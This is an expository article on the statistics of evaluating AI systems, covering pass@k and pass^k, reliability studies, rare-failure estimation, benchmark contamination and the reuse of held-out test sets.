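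### Three systems that average 92%

*pass@k* (read as "pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k runs of a case succeeds. *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. For a case with true pass rate p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The figure for a whole set is the average over its cases. With one run, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate. With more runs they move apart, by an amount that depends on how the failures are spread:

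| How the 92% comes about | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 92% of the time | nearly 100% | 72% | 43% |
| 80 cases always pass, 20 pass 60% of the time | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 92 cases always pass, 8 never do | 92% | 92% | 92% |

As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of cases that the system never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can pass at all.

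The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is the share of results that change when the team runs the set a second time. About 15 of the 100 results would change if every case had a 92% chance of passing, about ten if 20 cases had a 60% chance and the rest always passed, and none if the same eight cases always failed and the rest always passed.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and others, who ran each problem k times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. That count is noisy, so Chen and colleagues made more runs than they needed and averaged over them. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and estimated it in the same way. If c of n runs succeed, the estimates for one case are

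pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and is zero when there are fewer than k to choose from. Say eight of ten runs succeed. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a success and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Each group of four is a fair trial of four runs, which is why these estimates are right on average.

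Putting the observed pass rate into pᵏ, which here gives 0.8⁴, or 41%, overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose a case passes half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and we run it twice. The observed rate is 0, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its square averages 37.5%. The formula with C(c, k) gives 100% when both runs pass and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%. For pass@k, using the observed rate in the same way gives an underestimate on average.

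### Which measure suits which claim

A high pass@k supports the claim that a system is able to do a task, even if it usually fails. One good repair in 100 attempts, for example, is enough to show that a team's system is able to repair a certain fault. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

A user benefits from those extra successes only if there is a way to identify them. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best attempt. By that standard, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead submitted the attempt with the highest average probability per token, as assigned by the model.

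Luck also inflates pass@k. A system that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@20 of 99.7%. Pass@k is therefore good evidence of ability only when a blind guess would almost never pass.

Pass^k is the better measure for a claim that people can rely on the system. *τ-bench* simulates customers who ask a shop or an airline for help, and two customers with the same problem should get the same correct treatment. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of completing each task, and 61% if it always completed some tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure lies between the two, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

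But pass^k measures success on repeated runs of the same case. If a user brings four different cases, drawn at random, the chance that all four succeed is 0.92⁴, or 72%, for every system in the table. The advantage of the systems with a higher pass^4 is that someone can anticipate their failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) states that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted fixes, while failures that change from run to run do not.

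That advantage would disappear if the team had reliable automatic checks for each new repair. The system that passes each case 92% of the time would then be the best of the three, because it would repair almost everything within four attempts. Without such checks, it would be the hardest to supervise.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test built around pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently leading models answer questions that most people find easy. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks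 AI the Easiest Questions*.

The main measure, *family pass^4*, gives credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four runs on each of four prompts. If the prompts have pass rates p₁ to p₄, the chance of this is

family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴,

averaged over the families. The researchers ran each prompt six times. With the estimator above, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut its credit to a third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs of that prompt avoid the error.

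The companion measure is *family pass@4*, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. This could mean that the model gets each of the four prompts right in at least one of four runs, or only that at least one of the 16 answers is right, which is much easier.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single run and scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single answers right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

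Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the *Family Reliability Gap*. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for each of the twelve models they plot, so the gap adds little information beyond family pass^4.

Astra's drop from 97.8% to 92.4% could come from consistent failures on a few prompts rather than from answers that vary between runs. Family pass^4 requires 16 right answers in a row, so if Astra's errors had fallen at random over all prompts and runs, it would have scored 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. A model that gave the same answer every time and always failed 12 prompts, each in a different family, would also get 97.8% of single answers right, but its family pass^4 would be 91%. Astra's scores are close to that model's. Its 100% on family pass@4 rules out this explanation if the measure requires a success on every prompt,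 but not if one right answer per family is enough. Ordinary pass^4, calculated for each prompt separately, distinguishes answers that vary between runs from consistent failure on one variation.

The sample is also fairly small, at 136 families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which is right for prompts this closely related. With 136 families, Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 87% to 96% for Astra's score of 92.4%.

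These percentages don't measure performance on easy questions in general, because the exam's seed prompts were filtered. A seed prompt stayed in only if at least one of five models, all available by June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four runs, and if reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore leaves out easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time. Suppose one easy question in ten would survive this filter, and a model always passes the families built on the other nine. A score of 85.8% on the exam would then correspond to 98.6% on easy questions generally. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the exam's scores cannot be converted into failure rates for daily use.

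The filter also let in prompts that models rarely get wrong. With 20 runs in all, a prompt that every panel model answers correctly 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of producing at least one error, which keeps it in the exam. The panel's makeup may also have affected the ranking, because it had two models from Google and two from Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. Prompts that only OpenAI's models get wrong were less likely to enter the exam than prompts that only Google's or only Anthropic's models get wrong, and OpenAI's models came first and second on single answers.

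The exam is much better evidence that the best models still get some easy questions wrong, since searching for failures is a good way to establish that. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging only 90.8% on a single attempt, even though a seed stayed in the final set only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly.

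### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

The conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because they had errors, such as wrong answer keys.

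The researchers ran every task five times at temperature zero, and again with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs repeat from run to run | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
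| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its results and separates passes from failures | Better match; better separation on *τ-bench* only |
| Safety | How often the model breaks set rules, and how badly | Fewer violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

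This does not mean that newer models complete few extra tasks every time. The study measures outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the runs all agree, whether they all pass or all fail. A model that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. If its successor passes that task 80% of the time, true consistency falls to 0.36, while pass^4 rises from zero to 41%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, which is useful for studying how models behave. Someone who needs the task done every time should look at pass^k as well.

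Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of erratic models. A task that a model passes exactly half the time should get a consistency score of 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and the formula gives it 0.2 on average. Other limits include the study's use of only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and the age of its models. Even the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that lead Humanity's First Exam.

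How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Failures too rare to see

Five or even 16 runs cannot show that a system almost never fails. If each of the team's 100 cases failed once in 1,000 runs on average, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no failures in four runs of the whole set. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 100,000, and about three billion to show a rate below one in a billion.

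*Importance sampling* can measure lower failure rates by testing the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how common those cases are. For example, the team's system might corrupt only files with an unusual text encoding, which one file in 10,000 uses. A random sample of 1,000 files would probably contain none. If the team instead tests 500 files with that encoding and the system corrupts 100, the overall failure rate is 20% of one in 10,000, or one in 50,000. This assumes that the team knows how common the encoding is and that the system corrupts no other files.

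In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied what to do when nobody knows which inputs are dangerous. Following earlier work by Wu and Hilton, they estimated how often one particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, which has to search for inputs that trigger the token, often finds none for the rarest tokens. It then returns an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could mistake for safety.

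Other methods work with activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so that 1,000 real activations yield a million artificial ones. This assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which they often aren't, and the method tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

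Parulekar and Liu adapted *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. The method scores how close each activation comes to producing the token, keeps the closest ones, generates new activations near them and repeats. If a tenth get through each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million, although no stage involved anything rarer than one in ten. Parulekar and Liu drew the activations from a fitted approximation of those that real inputs would produce, so errors in that approximation carry over into the estimate.

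The best method depended on how errors were penalized. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this bias may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

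These experiments used very small models and single-token failures. The activation methods also need access to the network's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. A program repair can involve thousands of tokens and several tools, and the team would first need a way to score how close a run came to serious damage. The team can use the simpler approach now, by listing the ways a repair could do harm, testing each one heavily and weighting the results by how often those situations arise, but the estimate will leave out any danger not on the list.

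## What does a held-out case show that a published one does not?

All the estimates so far assume that the system had not encountered the cases before the test. That is hard to guarantee once a benchmark is public, because developers train language models on text from much of the web. If the team posts its 100 faulty programs online with their repairs, the next version of its system may pass a case by reproducing the posted repair from its training data.

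The *holdout method* keeps test cases away from a system until nobody will change it again. Suppose the system would pass a fraction p of the cases in the target population. If the team draws a case at random from that population after finishing the system, the system passes it with probability p. The pass rate over any number of such cases is an unbiased estimate of p, neither too high nor too low on average. This no longer holds if the cases influenced the system, because training may have taught it the repairs they need. The team still has to draw enough cases at random.

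Suppose 40 of the team's 100 cases leaked into the training data, and the system passes all 40 from memory. A score of 92 then means that it passed 52 of the other 60, or 87%. If a share λ of the cases leaked, and the system passes a fraction r of those and p of the rest,

score = p + λ(r − p),

which here is 0.867 + 0.4 × 0.133 = 0.92. The team cannot work out p from the score alone. It could write 100 new cases and compare the two results, but the expected gap of five points would have a standard error of 4.4 points, even if all the cases were independent. It would take about 260 cases in each set to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant gap.

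### Copies, equivalents and practice

Suppose one of the team's programs adds up a shop's daily sales but leaves out the last day. The training data might contain that program and its repair word for word, or a paraphrase with the variables renamed and the instructions reworded. It might contain a program that counts museum visitors and also leaves out the last day, which looks different but needs the same repair. Or it might contain thousands of short programs with other planted faults, which would give the system practice with the format without showing it the answer.

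Exact copies are the easiest to find. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of two openly documented models for questions from the MMLU exam. They found matches for 24% of the questions in OLMo-2's data and 1% in its predecessor's. Some matches were false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

Part of the increase may come from the filters that developers use to select good training text. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and used four filters to rank all the documents by quality. The filter used for OLMo-2 put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

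Finding a question in the training data does not show that a model benefited from it. Ten models from several developers scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the others. The models may have remembered the matched questions, but questions that circulate online may also be easier. Godey and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two explanations.

Paraphrased test questions are harder to catch than exact copies. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (August 2026) treats them as a separate kind of contamination. It rewrites all 1,319 GSM8K test questions but keeps the numbers and answers, so a model trained on the new versions cannot succeed by recalling the original wording.

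### A search for equivalent cases

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for training examples that were equivalent in substance to test cases, meaning that learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the test case. They called the presence of such examples *soft contamination*.

The researchers used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They took 1% of the data from its first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A second model turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each test case, the researchers found the closest matches in each of five training datasets and had a language model judge up to 100 of them per dataset. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that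 the language model had flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best published method for removing test cases from training data would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and even fewer of the MBPP ones. The search also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Olmo's developers have since dealt with these copies.

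Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some equivalents. But false alarms raise the figures. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of pairs, then with 100 candidates per problem it would report an equivalent for 63% of the problems that had none. This matters little for MBPP, where about 40% of close matches were equivalents, but it makes the CodeForces figure less certain.

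To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or artificial equivalents of half the cases in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark and training | Score before | Trained half | Untrained half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, copies | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28% → 28% |
| MuSR, equivalents | 66% | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28% → 28–30% |
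| ZebraLogic, copies | 37% | 48% | 43% | 50% → 50% |
| ZebraLogic, equivalents | 37% | 28–39% | 28–37% | 50% → 49–51% |
| MBPP, copies | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55% → 49% |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55% → 67% |

MuSR consists of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. Training a model on half of them raised its score on the other half by about 20 points, so it had learned something that applied to new MuSR cases. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR cases hardly changed the MuSR score.

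The other benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Training on equivalents barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one way of making them lowered the score by almost nine points. Training on MBPP equivalents also raised the score on HumanEval's programming problems by 12 points, which looks like a broader improvement. The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence too, because Olmo 3 was already scoring close to chance and might have needed to improve a lot before its score rose. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model produced larger gains, so the questions were not the only cause.

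A further experiment used a more realistic share of equivalent examples. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given test case. They put four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR cases into 10,000 training examples, trained three models, and compared them with models trained on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR not used in training. Olmo 3 showed no gap after five passes, and its later gap was partly due to a six-point fall in the clean model's score.

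Training data can contain equivalents of the test cases without making a benchmark faulty, since programmers also learn from exercises that resemble their later work. If the repairs the team needs are as well represented in the training data as the test cases are, the equivalents do not bias the estimate of the pass rate. The estimate is too high if the test consists of textbook faults and the team's own programs have unusual ones. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be useful even if its generalization were largely shallow, as long as its training covered all the common tasks.

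### Training on the test on purpose

Godey and colleagues built a family of French and English language models called Gaperon. They then continued training some of them on a mixture that deliberately included the test questions of many well-known benchmarks, which other developers try to keep out of their training data. They called the resulting models Garlic.

The version of Garlic with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 65% on MMLU, up from 52%, a smaller gain than one might expect from a model that had trained on the questions. Benchmark data had to make up 16% of the training mixture before the model's average score matched Qwen-2-7B's, a similar-sized competitor. Godey and colleagues suggest that the rest of the training data kept the model from memorising everything. When benchmark data made up more than 75%, the model did memorise the questions, but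 its scores collapsed if the test's formatting was even slightly different.

They also tested Garlic on four benchmarks that they had left out of the mixture:

| Benchmark | Before | 8% benchmark data | 16% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA | 39.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 54.8% |
| PROST | 32.8% | 33.1% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| StoryCloze | 74.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| ANLI | 40.5% | 41.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

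The score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose by up to 17 points, and the other scores changed little. A tester who tried to expose Garlic with a new medical benchmark might therefore have concluded that it was simply a better model, and in a sense it was. The training mixture contained the ordinary training questions of these benchmarks as well as the test questions, so the model may have learned medical facts or become better at answering exam questions, but the experiment does not show which. However, an AI judge rated the coherence, style and originality of Garlic's writing about half a point lower.

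### A new version of an old test

To measure contamination, Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems that matched GSM8K in human success rates, number of steps and size of answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat, for example, fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The strongest models had little or no gap, and even the models with large gaps solved many problems they could not have seen.

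Later work accepts the gaps but disputes their cause. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could come from memorisation, or from the new problems being harder in some way the matching missed. It proposes checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart by superficial features. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the study does not rule out explanations other than contamination.

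Stronger evidence of memorisation comes from *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which applied a detection method called CoDeC to four small models. The method flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K questions, depending on the model, but none in a version that redefined the arithmetic operations. The paper concludes that memorised text is the only remaining explanation. This conclusion is too strong, because redefining the operations also makes the problems unfamiliar, and the method might be responding to that unfamiliarity. A flag also doesn't show how many points a model gained from memory.

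The eight-point drop was measured in models from 2024. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with current models.

### Four ways to hold cases out

Testers can keep the cases secret, publish the cases but keep the answers secret, use cases written after the system's training data ends, or generate new cases for each test. Each design protects against different problems and leaves outsiders with different things to check:

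| Design | Protects against | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cases | Copies and paraphrases of the cases in training data | Only the description and any samples |
| Secret answers | Copied answers | The cases, but not the answer key |
| Cases written after the training cutoff | Copies of any kind from before the cutoff | Everything, once the test is over |
| Freshly generated cases | Recall of particular cases | Everything, if the tester publishes the generator |

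Secret cases give strong protection, but the public has to trust whoever holds them. If the answer key has an error or half the cases are near-duplicates, no outsider can find out. The secrecy can also fail during the test, because a tester who runs a commercial model over the internet sends every case to the company that owns it. Even if developers never see the cases, they can still use the scores to adjust their systems.

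Keeping only the answers secret allows more outside scrutiny than keeping the test cases secret too. The team could publish its faulty programs and withhold the automatic checks, and readers could then judge whether the faults were realistic. But a developer could have people or a stronger model repair the 100 programs and train on the results.

Cases written after the training cutoff don't have to be kept secret at first, and the tester can publish everything after the test. Zhou and colleagues did something close to this when they used LeetCode's newest problems to compare 16 models. The protection lasts only until developers train their next models, so the tester has to keep writing new cases. It also depends on the developer reporting the cutoff accurately and on the system having no web access during the test. A new case may still be essentially the same as an old one, as the search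 through Olmo 3's data suggests for programming contests.

A generator can produce any number of cases by putting new numbers or names into a template. The tester can let anyone inspect the generator and only has to keep the cases used in the test secret until it is over. But a developer can use the same generator to produce a million practice cases, so a high score may show only that the system has learned the template. New cases can also be accidentally harder than the originals, for instance if the generator picks larger numbers.

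### Sequestered testing at NIST

A new government programme uses the first design. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers cannot see. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data providers learn how leading models handle their task without running a test themselves.

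NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, all of which combine images with text:

| Test | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost |

Each dataset has a version number and a public test plan, so outsiders can check the method and the scoring rule, but not whether the labels are right or the images are typical. For that they have to rely on NIST, which has no model of its own to promote, and on the data providers, who must also keep the data private. The programme is still small. It began with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

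### Do secret benchmarks last longer?

If leaks were the main reason for high scores, secret benchmarks should stay difficult for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such a difference among 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score near its ceiling and its scores can no longer tell them apart. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

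R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Public and private benchmarks did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation.

That conclusion rests on only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, Wilson's formula would put the saturation rate for private benchmarks anywhere between 15% and 85%. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, not how quickly it got there, although the two groups were of similar age. Private benchmarks may therefore last longer than public ones, though nobody has shown that they do.

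The index also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, an unusual choice meant to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Counting its 500 questions as about 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With all 500, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When they tried the full counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little.

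If private benchmarks do saturate as fast as public ones, the reason could be real progress, since hiding the questions does not stop models from mastering the subject. Models could also have practiced on similar cases, which a test's public description makes possible. Or the set may be too small to separate good models. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger sets, but their index makes this likely by design, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

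The third explanation is a matter of sample size. To tell the others apart from recall, a tester can check where else the gain appears:

| Source of a higher public score | Gain on secret cases of the same kind? | Gain on related cases of another kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of leaked cases | No | No |
| Practice with that kind of case | Yes | No |
| Broader progress | Yes | Yes |

Most of the experiments fit one of these rows. The 2024 models with a large gap on GSM1k fit the first, if the new problems were equally hard. The strongest models had no such gap, so recall does not explain their scores on GSM8K. Olmo 3 fits the second row after training on MuSR, and the third after training on equivalents of MBPP. Saturated private benchmarks would fit either the second or the third, and more secret cases of the same kind could not show which. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend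 reporting, alongside the main benchmark, a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

Refreshing the cases does not guarantee a useful ranking. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly to limit contamination, yet its top five models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%. That is too far from 100% to call the tasks solved. The models may share the same weaknesses, which new questions of the same kind would not remove.

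The holdout method has the same limit even when it works perfectly. Suppose the team writes 100 new short programs with its 25 kinds of fault and keeps them on a computer with no internet connection, and the system passes 92. Leaked answers can't explain that result, but it still covers only short programs with one planted fault. If the 10,000 trials in NIST's genome test were independent, the standard error for a simple error rate would be at most half a percentage point, but all the trials would still be about checking genome variants. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on new data and tasks to be similar to performance on AITE's tasks.

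## How often can the same held-out set be used?

A computer with no internet connection keeps the team's 100 new programs secret, but the team still learns something about them from every score. Suppose the team rewords its prompt, sees the score rise from 92 to 94, and keeps the new wording. Part of that rise may be luck on these particular programs. The system would then fit the set slightly better than it fits the population, even though nobody has seen a case. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model because of a held-out score, the model and the held-out cases are no longer independent.

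### The best of 20 variants

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of its prompt, all with a true pass rate of 92%, and scores each one on 100 cases. Assume for now that the variants' errors are independent. If F(j) is the chance that one variant fails j cases or fewer, the best variant's expected number of failures is

(1 − F(0))²⁰ + (1 − F(1))²⁰ + (1 − F(2))²⁰ + …,

which comes to 3.4. The team should therefore expect its best variant to score 96.6%, although no variant is better than any other. The more variants it tries, the higher the best score:

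| Variants tried | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% |
| 5 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 97.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% |

A larger set reduces the effect. With 1,000 cases, the best of 20 would score about 93.6%.

The top scorer is still the best choice if the variants really do differ, but reporting its winning score as an estimate of its pass rate is a mistake, because selecting the highest score biases the estimate upward. The team can get an unbiased estimate by running the winner on 100 cases that played no part in the choice.

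A team with no fresh cases can at least widen its confidence interval. If the best variant passes 97 of 100 cases, the usual 95% Wilson interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. To be 95% confident that the intervals for all 20 variants contain their true pass rates, the team can compute each one at 99.75% confidence, which gives roughly 87% to 99% for the best variant. This correction works only if the team counts every variant it tested, including those it abandoned.

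The selection effect is usually smaller than 4.6 points, because the variants attempt the same cases and share most of their training. Suppose 90 of the cases are so easy that every variant passes them, and each variant has a one-in-five chance of passing each of the other ten. The average is still 92%, but the variants can now differ on only ten cases, so the best of 20 should score about 94.5%. Sharing cases does not remove ordinary sampling error, however. If the 100 cases happen to be easier than average for the population, all 20 scores will be too high.

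### Variants that respond to earlier scores

The calculation so far assumed that the team wrote all 20 prompts before it saw any scores. For k variants fixed in advance and n independent cases, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

The bound on the error grows very slowly with the number of variants tested, as √(log k/n) for k variants and n cases. With 10,000 cases, going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises the bound from 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

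Developers rarely work this way. They look at a score, change something and try again, so the later variants depend on the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how badly this can go on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

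Each kept sheet agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 100 questions and 100 random sheets, the final sheet should score about 70%. The same method would score 50% on new questions, because it uses no knowledge of the subject. Only the final sheet depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the result.

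The inflation from this attack grows as √(k/n). Here is how it compares with the bound for variants fixed in advance, on 10,000 questions:

| Submissions | 95% bound if all are fixed in advance | Expected inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | about 2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | about 7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | about 21 points |

This attack would not work directly on the team's set, because random text does not repair programs. But the team could do something similar by accident if it tried 100 small changes to its prompt and combined all the ones that happened to raise the score.

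### Limiting what each score reveals

One remedy is to tell developers less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out cases. For each variant, it works as follows:

1. It computes the variant's score on the development cases, which the developer may study freely, and on the held-out cases.
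2. If the two scores are close, it confirms that they are close and reveals nothing else.
3. If they are far apart, it gives the held-out score with some random noise added.

(The paper's introduction describes the noise as added to the development score, but the algorithm itself adds it to the held-out score.)

A developer whose changes carry over to new cases therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out set and can keep using it. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that the developer does not overfit too often. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Here it keeps any single case from influencing the answer much. That is hard with a small set. On the team's 100 cases, one case moves the score by a point, so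 noise large enough to hide that effect would also hide many real improvements.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, in which many people submit entries and watch a leaderboard. It uses only held-out cases:

1. Score the new entry without publishing the result.
2. If the entry beats the participant's best published score by more than a set margin, round its score and publish it as the new best.
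3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a margin of two points, the published score can rise at most 50 times from 0% to 100%, however many entries the participant sends, so most entries reveal very little. For k entries and n test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the participant uses all the earlier results to choose each entry, and that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k/n).

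A second version of the Ladder calculates its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. Suppose the team's best variant passes 92 cases. A new variant gains four cases and loses two, so it passes 94. Its two-point gain is smaller than its margin of about 2.5 points, so the team sees 92 again. A variant that gained four cases and lost one would pass 95. Its three-point gain would exceed its margin of 2.2 points, and the team would see the new score.

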